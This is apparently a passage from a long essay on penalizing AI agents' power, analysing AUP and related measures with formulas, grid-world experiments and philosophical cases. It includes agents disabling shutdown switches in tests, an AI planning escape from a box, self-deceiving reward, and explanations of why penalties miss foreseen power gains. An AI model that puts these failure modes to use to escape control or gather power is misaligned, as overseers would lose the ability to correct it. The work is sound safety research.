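The agent still needs to know something about the outside world. The delivery robot can't enter the workshop if the caretaker has cancelled its card, so a robot that is wrong about the caretaker is also wrong about its own abilities. Designers also have to choose the terms in which to express the auxiliary goals, though they don't have to list the things to protect. Filan asked Turner to consider a gas, which can be described by the position of every molecule or by its temperature and pressure. Random goals about individual molecules would be a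 poor measure of the changes that people care about. Turner replied that designers should express auxiliary goals in the same kind of terms as the agent's main reward.

Turner's reason for measuring the agent's abilities, and not those of the people the penalty is meant to protect, was largely practical. Designers know what actions a robot has available but would struggle to list a person's. He added that if people can correct the robot, and it stays able to do what they want, there is a limit to how much they can lose. He conceded that the robot's abilities can still differ from a person's, giving the example of a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than its owner. His argument also assumes that people can correct the robot, which an agent with too much power might prevent.

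### Working from the agent's own model

An agent that computes its own penalty needs information to compute it from. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) studied this problem for everything an agent might value, not just power. He was responding to Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent that values what it observes will use the box to show itself the highest possible reward, whatever is happening in the world.

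Hibbard proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its experience, and then calculate utility from the state of the world according to that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. Deceiving his own eyes would not make them any happier. In symbols, the utility of a history of actions and observations *h* is

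$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here *q* is the agent's most probable model and *z* is a possible history of the hidden facts in that model. The agent calculates the value of each history and weights that value by the history's probability under *q*.

In one of Hibbard's examples, an environment has three hidden switches that usually follow a fixed pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong setting. The agent sees two of the switches and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but then it would lose track of the pattern after the next error and its guesses would gradually become no better than chance, so it leaves them alone. Hibbard notes that the third switch in the utility function is the one in the agent's model, not the one in the environment. The agent cares about the real switch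 but can evaluate its options only with its model.

Replacing utility with power in this scheme gives believed power, so a penalty on believed power at least depends on a quantity the agent can supply.

A penalty on believed power could still treat the same uncertainty very differently depending on how the agent represents it. Hibbard's agent and BoMAI each plan with only their most probable model. Suppose the robber treats each of the ten codes as a separate model and thinks one slightly more likely than the rest, at 11%. If he plans with that model alone, he will calculate that he is certain to open the safe. If he instead has one model in which the code is unknown, he will put his chance at 11%.

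Hibbard's remedy for self-deception also doesn't directly apply to a penalty. In his example, accurate observations increase the agent's expected utility, so it has a reason to keep them. Information tends to increase believed power too, but the agent is penalized for that increase. If the robber can read the banker's diary today and never again, reading it raises his believed power from 0.1 to 1, so a penalty gives him a reason not to read it. That may be desirable in a robber, but the same penalty could discourage the delivery robot from reading a floor plan.

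Hibbard acknowledges other limits. He offers examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents, and he notes that an agent could learn the wrong model from coincidences in its experience. The model it learns might also contain nothing that corresponds to the things its designers want it to value.

### How AUP calculates its penalty

AUP, which Turner developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, puts much of this into practice. For each auxiliary goal *i*, the agent estimates *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the value it could attain by taking action *a* in state *s* and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalized reward in the first version is

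$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The top of the fraction adds up the changes in attainable value. The bottom is the total value the agent could attain after waiting, and dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. For the delivery robot's key card, attainable value changes by 0.46 for the workshop goal and by 0 for the loading dock goal, and the total after waiting is 1.16, so the fraction is about 0.40. At λ = 0.67, Turner's default, the penalty for the card is 0.27 and the shortcut isn't worth taking.

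The robot need not know these values in advance. It can learn them by Q-learning, a standard method that corrects an estimate after every step. Suppose the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s′*. For each auxiliary goal, it then does the following:

1. It calculates a new target by adding the reward that this goal gives for the step to the discounted value of the best action it knows in *s′*.
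2. It moves its old estimate of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) towards the target by a fraction α of the difference.

It also makes the same update for the penalized reward, calculating the penalty from its current auxiliary estimates. Turner proves that these estimates converge with probability 1.

Until the robot's value estimates converge, the penalty can miss real gains in power. Suppose the robot knows the value of reaching the workshop but has never used the card to get there. Suppose also that α is 1, so each target replaces the old estimate. While exploring, the robot takes the card and walks two steps to the workshop. This first run corrects only the value of the last step, because the updates for the earlier actions used old estimates. The second run corrects the value of the step before that, and the third corrects the value of taking the card. The card gives the robot the same access on all three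 runs, but the penalty for taking it is zero until the third.

These estimates come close to believed power, although an agent that learns this way has only a table of the results it expects, based on its experience so far, and no explicit world model.

### Experiments in small grid worlds

Turner first tested AUP in 2019 in five small grid worlds. In each of them, an agent that cared only about its reward might cause a particular side effect:

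- In *Options*, the agent has to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner from which it can't be moved.
- In *Damage*, it has to avoid bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In *Correction*, it must not disable a switch that will otherwise shut it down after two steps.
- In *Offset*, it earns its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and must not put the vase back.
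- In *Interference*, it must not block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agents had 30 auxiliary goals, whose rewards Turner drew at random for every state. Each agent learned over 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, moving at random for the first 4,000 and then mostly following its best estimates. Turner scored it 1 for completing the task and subtracted 2 for causing the side effect, a deduction the agent never saw. He also tested versions that changed one or more parts of the design.

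| Version | How it worked | Tests it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Planned ahead and compared each action with waiting | None |
| Model-free AUP | Learned by trial and error and compared one step ahead | Correction |
| Starting-state AUP | Compared with the start of the episode | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction AUP | Compared with a world where the agent had never acted | Offset |
| Decrease AUP | Penalized only losses of attainable value | Correction |
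| Standard | No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

Five random goals were enough to produce good behaviour, even though none of them mentioned crates or people. The agent never finished the task when the weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, which made the fraction in the formula exactly 1, so finishing earned 1 − λ.

### Planning versions and learning versions

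Full and model-free AUP both used the auxiliary values that the model-free agent had learned, and differed in how far ahead they compared those values. So although the contrast between them looks like a test of actual against believed power, it isn't one.

Turner explains the failure in Correction with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. His discount factor was 0.996, so staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. The agent can attain 250 if it disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step, because it can still disable the switch on the next. The model-free agent calculates a difference of 1 and disables the switch. The planning agent compares disabling the switch with waiting until the ninth step, by which time it would have been shut down, and calculates a difference of 250.

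The model-free agent's estimates did not cause this failure, because waiting one step does leave it with nearly all its power. A penalty based on perfect knowledge would fail in the same way if it looked only one step ahead, so the length of the baseline can matter as much as whose estimates are used to compute it.

The successes also could not show which kind of power is the better target. These worlds had only dozens of states and predictable rules, so after thousands of episodes an agent's estimates should have been close to the true values for most purposes, and the two penalties would have been nearly the same. An experiment to compare them would need to calculate one penalty from true values and the other from deliberately faulty estimates, with everything else held fixed.

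There is some evidence that poor estimates weaken the penalty. In Options, AUP worked best with a discount factor of about 0.996 and did worse as the factor approached 1. Turner attributes this decline to the agent needing more experience to learn its auxiliary values at higher discount factors.

### Experiments in the Game of Life

Turner's later experiments used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The reward did not depend on whether the agent left green patterns alone, and the side-effect score measured how far it had disturbed them. SafeLife has billions of possible states, so random goals over all of them would have been far too hard to learn. Turner instead used a neural network to compress the agent's view of the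 grid into one number, which served as the only auxiliary reward.

He compared AUP with the same training method without a penalty. In the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects. With more green patterns on the board, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward. In the removal task, it prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. AUP did best overall in a task where new cells appeared at random, causing 39% as many side effects and earning 111% as much reward. A simpler penalty on any change to the cells prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks without random cells, but agents trained with it usually earned no reward when cells appeared at random.

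The quality of the estimates seems to have mattered here too. When the network compressed the view into more than one number, the auxiliary values became harder to learn and side effects generally increased. But these errors were in the designers' frozen network, not necessarily in the agent's beliefs.

One compressed number is also hard to justify as a measure of general power. Turner suspects it worked because the values an agent can attain for different goals tend to rise and fall together, so destroying patterns lowers most of them at once. The SafeLife tasks measured damage to patterns, and Correction was the only grid world that tested anything much like seeking power.

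### Power gained without a motive

An argument from incentives applies only to power that an agent is trying to get. The delivery robot that underestimates what its key card opens takes the card to use the shortcut, and also gains access to the workshop. It had no motive to gain that access, and a penalty on believed power does nothing to prevent it.

A defender of penalizing believed power can reply that gaining power by accident is less dangerous than seeking it. An agent that wants power will take every opportunity it recognizes and protect the power it has. If it gains power by accident, it may also lose it by accident, and in the meantime it doesn't know what it could do. Designers can guard against accidents by ordinary means, such as not letting caretakers hand out cards that open the workshop.

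This reply is weaker if the agent later finds out what it has. Suppose the robot tries its card on the workshop door and the door opens. From then on it has a working card whether it acts or waits, so the two don't differ under a stepwise baseline. The robot was not penalized for taking the card, because it didn't know what the card could do, and it is not penalized for keeping the card now that it knows.

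An agent can also gain power systematically without recognizing it. Training reinforces whatever has earned reward, so a robot might learn to accept every access card it is offered because runs with cards finished sooner. It could collect access as steadily as a robot that wanted access, without ever estimating what else the cards open. A penalty based on the robot's beliefs would not apply to these gains.

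Turner raised a related doubt on AXRP, saying that AUP does not address "inner alignment", the problem of getting a trained agent to pursue the objective its designers gave it. An agent that has learned some other goal may not subtract the penalty when it plans, even if it judges its own power correctly.

The case for penalizing believed power is strongest for an agent that plans with an explicit world model and includes the penalty in its planning. Even then, the penalty may have no effect if the agent predicts so well that its estimate of its own power already includes the power it is about to gain.

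## The case for penalizing the power an agent actually has

A delivery robot with a working key card to the workshop can get in even if it doesn't know what the card opens. It might roll in by mistake and knock over a rack of solvents, or the door might lock behind it and keep the porter from reaching its off switch. The harm an agent can do, and how hard it is for people to stop or correct it, depend on what it can do in the real environment.

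Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar reason for limiting power within teams of AI agents. An agent with great influence over its teammates' rewards can ruin those rewards if it breaks down, if someone attacks the system, or if its incentives change. Limiting its influence reduces the damage whatever the cause, but a penalty on believed power deals only with the agent's own motives. If a thief takes control of the delivery robot, the thief's knowledge about the card matters, not the robot's.

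Agents can also collect the means to power without knowing what they are useful for. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad, who is sceptical about catastrophic power-seeking, notes that many such examples involve very simple systems. He also distinguishes being able to gain something from being willing to. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

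A penalty on actual power doesn't account for this difference, so it penalizes a scrupulous agent as much as a ruthless one. Designers may have to accept this drawback if they can't tell the two apart, and Thorstad grants that some faulty goals may escape detection. Designers must then choose between full-information power and informed power, which have different faults.

### Counting every plan that would work

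Turner's formal measure is a version of full-information power. It applies to a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The measure is the value of the best plan from the current state, averaged over possible reward functions:

$$P(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V^*_R(s)\right]$$

Here *D* is the distribution over reward functions, and *V*\*ᵣ(*s*) is the value of the best plan from state *s* under reward function *R*.

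An agent at a fork can go left to a single dead end or right to a choice of three. Each dead end has its own fixed reward, drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, which the agent receives at every step after reaching it. If the agent cares mostly about the long run, only these rewards matter. The dead end on the left gives 1/2 per step on average, while the best of the three on the right gives 3/4. Going right therefore gives the agent more power and is the better choice under three quarters of the reward functions.

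The result seems to depend on how one counts states. If the dead end on the left were really a million states that look alike to us, the best of them would give a reward of almost 1, and the left path would give more power. Turner replies that the number of states is a matter of fact. Designers decide what information the agent receives and which actions it can take, the environment determines what follows each action, and together these determine the model. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent whose input is the game screen sees one particular screen after a ghost kills it. Counting that screen as a million states would misdescribe the agent's input. The model does not include the agent's beliefs, so power calculated from it is actual power.

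Critics answered that choosing the agent's inputs is a modelling decision, and some choices make the measure useless for a penalty. One example is a chatbot whose state is a record of every message so far, including those it sends after the customer has left. Each message leads to a new state, and the chatbot always has the same number of messages to choose from. If every state has an independent random reward, the chatbot's power is the same in all of them. Turner accepts this and sees no problem for his theory, because nothing in such a model can expand or restrict what the chatbot can write. But it is a serious problem for a penalty. One critic imagined a message that tricks the customer into starting a program that seizes most of the world's computers, and a penalty based on the chatbot's model would be zero for sending that message.

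Turner himself raised another difficulty in a short talk posted online under the name TurnTrout. A prisoner faces a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot him. Human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone watching. For almost any goal, the prisoner's best plan is to make those twitches and then pursue the goal. His average optimal value is therefore still high, although most people would call him powerless. Readers of the talk were unsure how likely such twitches are to exist, though one cited epilepsy as a reason to take the idea seriously.

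A less exotic case is an agent with a network connection, which can send any string of characters. If some string would exploit a flaw that nobody has discovered, the agent's full-information power includes control of the flawed system from the moment it connects.

A measure that is high almost everywhere produces small penalties, because the penalty depends on changes in power. Suppose the prisoner's full-information power is 0.97 in front of the soldiers and 0.99 if he gets them to leave. At λ = 0.5, the penalty for sending them away is only 0.01. If the measure included only plans he could think of, his power might rise from 0.02 to 0.90, and the penalty would be 0.44. Similarly, an administrator's password adds little to the full-information power of an agent that could already have broken in with the right string. Designers could raise λ to compensate, but that would also increase the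 penalties for the small changes in power that ordinary work causes.

Full-information power does register the network connection itself, while people can still refuse it. That caution is useful to a designer deciding whether an agent should have a connection at all. But many agents need one for their work, and once they have it, the penalty registers little more.

### Counting only the plans an agent could find

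Turner's preferred solution replaces the perfect planner with a learning algorithm *A*. The algorithm takes a history of observations *h* and a goal *g*, and produces a plan. One gives it the same history with many different goals and scores each plan by its results:

$$P_A(h) = \operatorname{avg}_{g}\; V\left(A(h,g),\, M,\, g\right)$$

This is informed power, where *A* includes both the agent's beliefs and its reasoning. Power in this sense consists of opportunities that the agent could easily exploit. For the prisoner, *A* would be an algorithm of roughly human ability. Whatever goal it received, it would be very unlikely to find the right twitches, so the prisoner would score low.

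Turner also likes this version because it explains what power means in a universe where each person will take only one course of action. It may be unclear what else a person could have done in that universe, but one can still ask what plan the same algorithm would have produced for a different goal.

Informed power reflects an agent's gains in knowledge and intelligence. Suppose an agent has a copy of a locked file and can test one five-digit code per second. In an hour it can test 3,600 of the 100,000 codes, so its chance of opening the file is 3.6%. A processor ten times as fast raises that chance to 36%. The agent's full-information power over the file is 1 in both cases. Tarsney counts information and cognitive enhancement among the clear ways to gain power, but a penalty on full-information power can miss both.

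In the same example, much depends on the limit that designers set on the search. If they allow the slower agent a day instead of an hour, its chance is 86%. Ben Pace, who heard Turner's talk, asked how anyone could tell which plans a person or an AI system can find. He worried that an AI system might cross a threshold and see new ways of taking control. Turner suggested giving the algorithm a limited history or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer. A designer who sets the limit too low will underestimate the agent's power when the agent becomes better at finding plans.

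Filan asked whether real agents have an input where a different goal could be supplied. A neural network trained to play Atari games may have a goal, but nobody can easily swap it for another. Turner replied that treating people as algorithms with a goal input is a useful way to understand what they mean by power, even if it isn't literally true. He agreed that the lack of such an input would be a real worry for anyone who tried to implement the measure. The problem is smaller for agents built on language models, since users give them objectives in ordinary words. Designers can give one such agent many objectives and see what it achieves, although it may pursue an assigned objective less resourcefully than one it had acquired in training.

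Any measure of power that averages over goals, including full-information and believed power, needs a rule for choosing those goals. A listener called habryka asked which goals to use. If most of them were strange goals that favour being unable to act, power would hardly matter. For systems with finitely many states, Turner proposed drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Tarsney's conditions for a randomly drawn goal include that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that shuffling the utilities among the outcomes gives an equally likely assignment.

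A reader of the talk noticed a circularity that affects only measures based on the agent's own plans. If the agent would still obey the power penalty while pursuing an auxiliary goal, it would avoid taking power, and the measure would show what it is willing to do instead of what it is able to do. If it would not obey, the measure describes a different agent. The reader suggested having the agent penalize how well it *expects* to do if given each goal. That calculation is easier to define, but the measure is again one of believed power.

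### Does ignorance remove power?

Philosophers who study power between people have met similar cases. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, treats an agent's power as, at its core, the capacity to obtain what it might want. He tests for power by asking whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. A robber who knows a safe's code passes this test, but one who is sure of a wrong code lacks the power to open the safe, because it would stay shut even if he wanted it open. These results match informed power.

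In one of Abizadeh's examples, a household spirit has arranged things so that a master treats a slave well whenever he tries to treat her badly, and badly whenever he tries to treat her well. While the master doesn't know this, he never gets what he prefers, and so never exercises his power. Once he learns it, he aims for the opposite of what he wants and gets what he wants. His options and their effects are the same throughout. His full-information power over how he treats her is complete from the start, but his informed power goes from none to complete when he learns how his actions work.

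*power and luck (2012)* quotes Keith Dowding's definition of power as the "probability of getting what you want if you act" across possible worlds that differ from the real one only in other people's preferences. Under this definition, not knowing a safe's code similarly lowers an agent's power, because the agent doesn't know the code in those worlds either.

Philosophers of action discuss an example similar to the soldiers one, in which a weak chess player plays the world champion Anatoly Karpov. She can physically make every move in some winning sequence, but Howard-Snyder argues that she cannot beat him, because she doesn't know that those moves would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action, so the argument bears on power too.

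However, ignorance does not always remove power. Abizadeh describes a prime minister who cannot reliably predict the consequences of any of her options. He thinks it would be absurd to conclude that her office gives her no power over what happens beyond the act itself. Her case suggests that a measure of informed power shouldn't require an agent to foresee every result. The formula above meets this condition because it scores whatever the agent's plans achieve, including results the agent did not predict.

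Philosophers disagree about whether benefits that people receive without acting count as power. According to Abizadeh, Goldman (1972) held in *Toward a theory of social power* that power must operate through an agent's actions. Dowding and Brian Barry also don't count these benefits as power, and Dowding calls them systematic luck. Abizadeh disagrees, citing a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess what he wants and do it before he says a word. An AI agent could be in the godfather's position if other programs tried to anticipate its goals. A measure that scored only the agent's own plans, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, would miss this power.

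In a case from Peter Morriss, a man takes out his wallet to give alms and a thief robs him. Abizadeh counts this as a failure to exercise power, because the man helped cause the robbery but did not want it. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* similarly sets aside what a body does by accident, such as displacing water when it falls into a pond. These distinctions help explain why the prisoner seems powerless even if some twitch would save him. They are less useful to a designer who also wants to prevent accidents, because a robot's collision with a rack of solvents does damage whether or not it was an exercise of power.

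### A measure that allows for mistakes

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power separates what people expect from what they would achieve. They show how to include limited reasoning in the calculation by assuming that people act partly from habit and partly by choosing among options with some chance of error. A parameter β controls how reliably a person picks the best option.

Suppose an AI system offers a person *k* options, each of which achieves a different goal. Leaving habit aside, the probability that the person picks the right one for their goal is

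$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

Heitzig and Potham use an exponent of two to reward reliability, so the effective number of goals the person can achieve is *k* × *p*². At β = 3, a menu of 19 options gives a probability *p* of 0.53 and an effective number of 5.3, while a menu of 100 options gives 0.17 and 2.8. This person does best with about 19 options, although a perfect chooser would gain from every extra one. Similarly, an AI agent with thousands of software tools may have less informed power than the number of tools suggests.

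Allowing for mistakes also matters when a person asks for something irreversible. In a simple model where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, Heitzig and Potham's AI system asks for confirmation twice before it obeys.

The measure allows for human mistakes, but errors in the AI system's own world model can still distort it. All these figures come from that model, including the person's habits and reliability, their expectations about other people, and the results of their choices. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models that lead to wishful thinking. If the system overestimated β, for example, it would offer a menu too long for the person to use and calculate that it had made them more powerful.

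One experiment tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the AI system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The system could learn that environment by trial and error, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when its model of the environment is badly wrong.

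Heitzig and Potham also mention that the system could gain power inadvertently. It might do research and share its findings with people who can understand only some of them. Only the system could use the rest, so it could end up with more power than the people it was trying to help. To penalize that gain, a designer could calculate the AI system's own power in the same way, preferably with a model that someone else had checked.

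### Computing the penalty from the true environment

During training, designers can compute a penalty on an agent's actual power from the simulator and build it into the reward. The agent doesn't need to know how much power it has, so the objection that an agent can't act on facts it doesn't have doesn't apply at this stage.

Li and Dennis did this with teams of agents in computer games. Their penalty concerns the power of one agent over another, which they define as

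$$\text{power of } j \text{ over } i = \text{return to } i \text{ if } j \text{ acts as usual} - \text{return to } i \text{ if } j \text{ does its worst for one step}$$

This is narrower than power over a wide range of goals, since it covers only the harm that *j* could do to *i*'s reward. But it doesn't depend on what *j* believes or wants. Li and Dennis penalize *i* for leaving itself exposed to that harm.

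In the simplest game, one move earns a player 3 points but lets the opponent reduce this to 0, and a safer move guarantees 2. The risky move gives the opponent 3 points' worth of power, so with a penalty of λ per point it is worth 3 − 3λ. The player should choose the safe move whenever λ is above 1/3.

The next experiment used a version of the cooking game Overcooked. One cook has tomatoes, the other has onions, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a nearby pot, and each also has a private pot further away. They can make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot, but the other cook can then ruin a soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight soups and neither can ruin the other's.

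The more successful of the two training methods, PRIM, uses a simulator that can return to an earlier state. At each step, PRIM works out what would have happened if the other cook had taken a harmful action, and lowers the reward according to the loss that action would have caused. With λ at 0.25, the cooks' reward fell from about 105 to 94, while the measured power over them fell from 217 and 204 to 86 and 77. In another version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points. There, PRIM reduced the average power over the two cooks from about 140,000 and 242,000 to less than 140 each, and reward again fell by about ten points. The figures without a penalty varied widely between runs, partly because the cooks could swap roles.

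Even with a perfect simulator, Li and Dennis had to estimate part of the penalty. They trained one network to find the most harmful action and another to predict the later rewards. To calculate the true power, they had to try every action and play out the rest of the game. This was so slow that they did it only once every several hundred training iterations. When they removed the reward predictions and played out the games instead, training was too slow for the cooks to earn any reward.

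Their other method, SBPR, occasionally lets an adversary control a teammate's action, so the agent experiences the harm that its teammate could do. The method doesn't calculate power, but Li and Dennis prove that a game with a suitable chance of such interference has the same payoffs as one with a power penalty. In the explosion game the chance was only one in 10,000 per step, too low for the method to work reliably, and the average power over one of the cooks was still about 297,000.

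A simulator may use facts about an agent's power that the agent can't observe. Li and Dennis's agents saw the full state of the game, but the delivery robot might not. Suppose every key card opens the shortcut gate, half of them also open the workshop, and the robot can't tell which. At λ = 0.5, a card that opens the workshop carries a penalty of about 0.12, so the average penalty is about 0.06. The shortcut is worth 0.07, so the robot learns to accept every card. If it could tell the cards apart, it would refuse the ones that open the workshop. A penalty on actual power can therefore teach an agent to avoid only the gains in power that come with some sign it can observe, though it doesn't have to understand what the sign means.

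Designers can also measure informed power by testing how well the robot performs. They could give the robot a card in the simulator, tell it to reach the workshop, record how well it does, and repeat this for other goals. They then don't have to guess which plans the robot can find, as long as it tries as hard in the test as it would elsewhere.

### What training cannot reach after deployment

Once training ends, the agent keeps the habits it learned from the penalty, but nobody is computing the penalty any more. For example, a robot that learned in a simulator to refuse plastic key cards may still accept a door code sent by radio if the simulator contained no door codes.

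Li and Dennis found that even in a game, it matters which states the penalty covers. If designers penalize power only as measured from the starting state, the agents have no reason to limit it after a teammate does something unexpected, and they may go back to relying on the teammate that just failed. Li and Dennis therefore apply the penalty in every state. They also start some training games from random positions, so that the agents learn accurate values for situations they would normally avoid. The designers of a game can generate those situations, but nobody can list every situation a robot will meet in an office building.

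PRIM also depends on returning the simulator to an earlier state after trying a harmful action, which is impossible in a real building. Li and Dennis suggest that agents could learn a simulator instead. But a learned simulator is a world model, and it may be wrong about the doors and cards that matter.

Designers can keep testing an agent after deployment, and can restrict its access or retrain it if they find that it has gained power. Between tests, the agent may find a password or learn to use a tool, which could give it power that nobody has measured. If it has to compute its own penalty then, it can penalize only the power it believes it has.

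## Whether the penalty registers power gains by an agent that predicts well

An agent that plans well counts on resources before it has them. If a delivery robot is certain that the caretaker will hand it a key card in a minute, its plans already include the card, and its estimate of what it can attain hardly changes when the card arrives. A penalty on increases in that estimate would be close to zero, even though the robot can now open the workshop.

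### Shah's objection

Turner defines an event's impact on an agent as the change it causes in the agent's belief about how well it can get what it wants. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has worked with Turner, pointed out in an online exchange about AUP that only events the agent failed to predict can change that belief. Suppose an agent lives in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one possible result, knows how that world works, and always follows the best plan for its goal. It foresees everything it will attain. It could take over every computer on Earth without revising its belief about how well it can get what it wants, so a penalty on impact in Turner's sense would never apply.

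Turner added that the same is true on average in worlds that involve chance. He asked what people are comparing an agent with when they think it is gaining power. In a sense, the agent always had that power, and they have only just noticed. This made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power", though he still endorsed his definition of power. Shah did not think the objection ruled out AUP in practice, since nobody is going to build a perfectly optimal agent.

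Rob Miles asked a similar question after the talk that Turner posted under the name TurnTrout. An AI system confined to a box would have more power if it got out, but Miles asked whether it already has that power once it has thought of a good plan for getting out. Turner called this "the big issue" with defining power by optimal plans. An agent with consistent beliefs does not expect to gain power, and it registers a gain only when something surprises it, such as when it thinks escape is too hard and then someone lets it out.

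Suppose an agent values being outside its box at 100 and being stuck inside at 10. If it sees no way out, its attainable value is 10, so it registers a gain of 90 when a guard unexpectedly opens the box. A second agent with the same values has an escape plan with a 95% chance of working, and will be stuck for good if the plan fails. Its attainable value before it escapes is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10, or 95.5, so it registers a gain of 4.5 when it gets out. The penalty is therefore twenty times larger for the first agent, which escaped by accident, than for the second, which planned its escape.

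### Why the expected change is zero

If the plotter's plan fails, its attainable value falls from 95.5 to 10, a loss of 85.5. The possible gain and the possible loss are both 4.275 when weighted by their probabilities, so they cancel.

They cancel for any agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and follows its best plan. Let *V*ₜ be the agent's attainable value at step *t*, *r*ₜ the reward for that step and γ the discount factor. Now add the reward collected so far to the value of the future, with both discounted to the starting date:

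$$M_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{t-1} r_{t-1} + \gamma^t V_t$$

The agent never expects this total to change:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[M_{t+1}\right] = M_t$$

Here 𝔼ₜ is an average weighted by the agent's beliefs at step *t*. The proof is short:

1. Attainable value is the value of the best available action, so *V*ₜ is the highest value of 𝔼ₜ[*r*ₜ + γ*V*ₜ₊₁] that any action offers.
2. The agent takes that action, so 𝔼ₜ[*r*ₜ + γ*V*ₜ₊₁] for the action it takes equals *V*ₜ.
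3. Multiplying both sides by γᵗ and adding the rewards already collected gives the result.

An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. A robber who is 90% sure of a code may become more or less sure when he tests it, but the average of his possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is, must be 90%. An onlooker who knows more can expect a change that the agent does not, as when the guard has decided to open the box and knows that the agent's estimate is about to rise.

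The result also requires that *V*ₜ measures the goal the agent is pursuing, that the agent follows the best plan for that goal, and that later values are discounted to the same starting date. If the agent pursues some other goal or makes a mistake, its action is worth at most as much as the best one, so the expected total for the measured goal falls or stays the same. A Bayesian agent that values its future by its best plans never expects the total to rise, whatever it does.

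Designers could instead penalize the absolute size of each change after it happens, so that gains and losses no longer cancel. The plotter would then expect a penalty based on 4.275 + 4.275, or 8.55. But it could reduce that figure to 0.18 by raising its plan's chance of success to 99.9%. This would penalize surprise, so the penalty would be smallest for the agents most certain to escape.

### A button five steps away

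AUP compares attainable values without discounting them to a common starting date, so it can register some gains that the agent foresaw. Suppose a button worth 100 under an auxiliary goal is five steps away, in a deterministic world that the agent understands perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the attainable value of that goal is 100 × 0.9⁵, or about 59. As the agent walks to the button, that value rises to 66, 73, 81, 90 and finally 100. AUP registers a total gain of 41 over the five steps.

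The agent's attainable value rises during the walk because the button gets closer and its value is discounted less, not because the agent has learned anything. Discounted to the start of the walk, the button is worth 59 at every step.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the attainable value starts at 95.1 and the total gain is 4.9. At 0.996, the factor Turner used in his grid worlds, the gain is about 2. Without discounting, the gain is zero. The penalty is therefore weakest for patient agents, which have the most reason to spend time gathering resources before using them.

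A penalty registers the gain more easily when its horizon is shorter. Modirshanechi (2025) proposes measuring an agent's sense of control by how ready it is to reach a randomly chosen goal in a single step once it learns the goal. A one-step measure registers no gain from the button until the agent is standing next to it, and then registers the full 100. But such a measure also misses every slow route to power until the last step. An agent could spend months winning an administrator's trust, and the measure would register nothing until the administrator was about to hand over a password.

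### What the do-nothing baseline adds

The conservation result limits how an estimate can change over time, but not how much it can differ between two actions available at the same moment. AUP makes the second kind of comparison, between acting and doing nothing. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, distinguishes actions that reduce what an agent can attain, relative to doing nothing, from actions that increase it. Apart from the effect of discounting, a foreseen action can increase what the agent can attain only if doing nothing would let an opportunity lapse.

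If the button will always be there, waiting only delays the agent by one step, so the baseline registers the same small gains as before. Turner's method of imagining several idle steps after each option doesn't change this, because the button is still there when the idling ends.

Now suppose the button is just inside a room that a porter will lock in five steps. The agent can get in only if it sets off immediately, so waiting reduces the attainable value to zero.

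| Discount factor | Value at the start | Total gain from the walk | First step compared with waiting, room always open | First step compared with waiting, room about to be locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 6.6 | 65.6 |
| 0.99 | 95.1 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 96.1 |
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With the porter on his way, the baseline registers the button even for a perfectly patient agent that foresaw everything, but it registers the button too often. Pausing at any of the five steps would forfeit the button, so an agent that doesn't discount is penalized five times for the same gain of 100. Imagining that the agent idles after each step corrects this, because an agent that takes one step and then idles is also locked out. The difference is therefore zero until the last step, which takes the agent into the room.

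The baseline therefore works best for opportunities that are about to disappear and for threats such as an imminent shutdown. It is much less effective for resources that will still be available tomorrow, such as a cloud service that rents computers to anyone who can pay.

### Goals the agent is not pursuing

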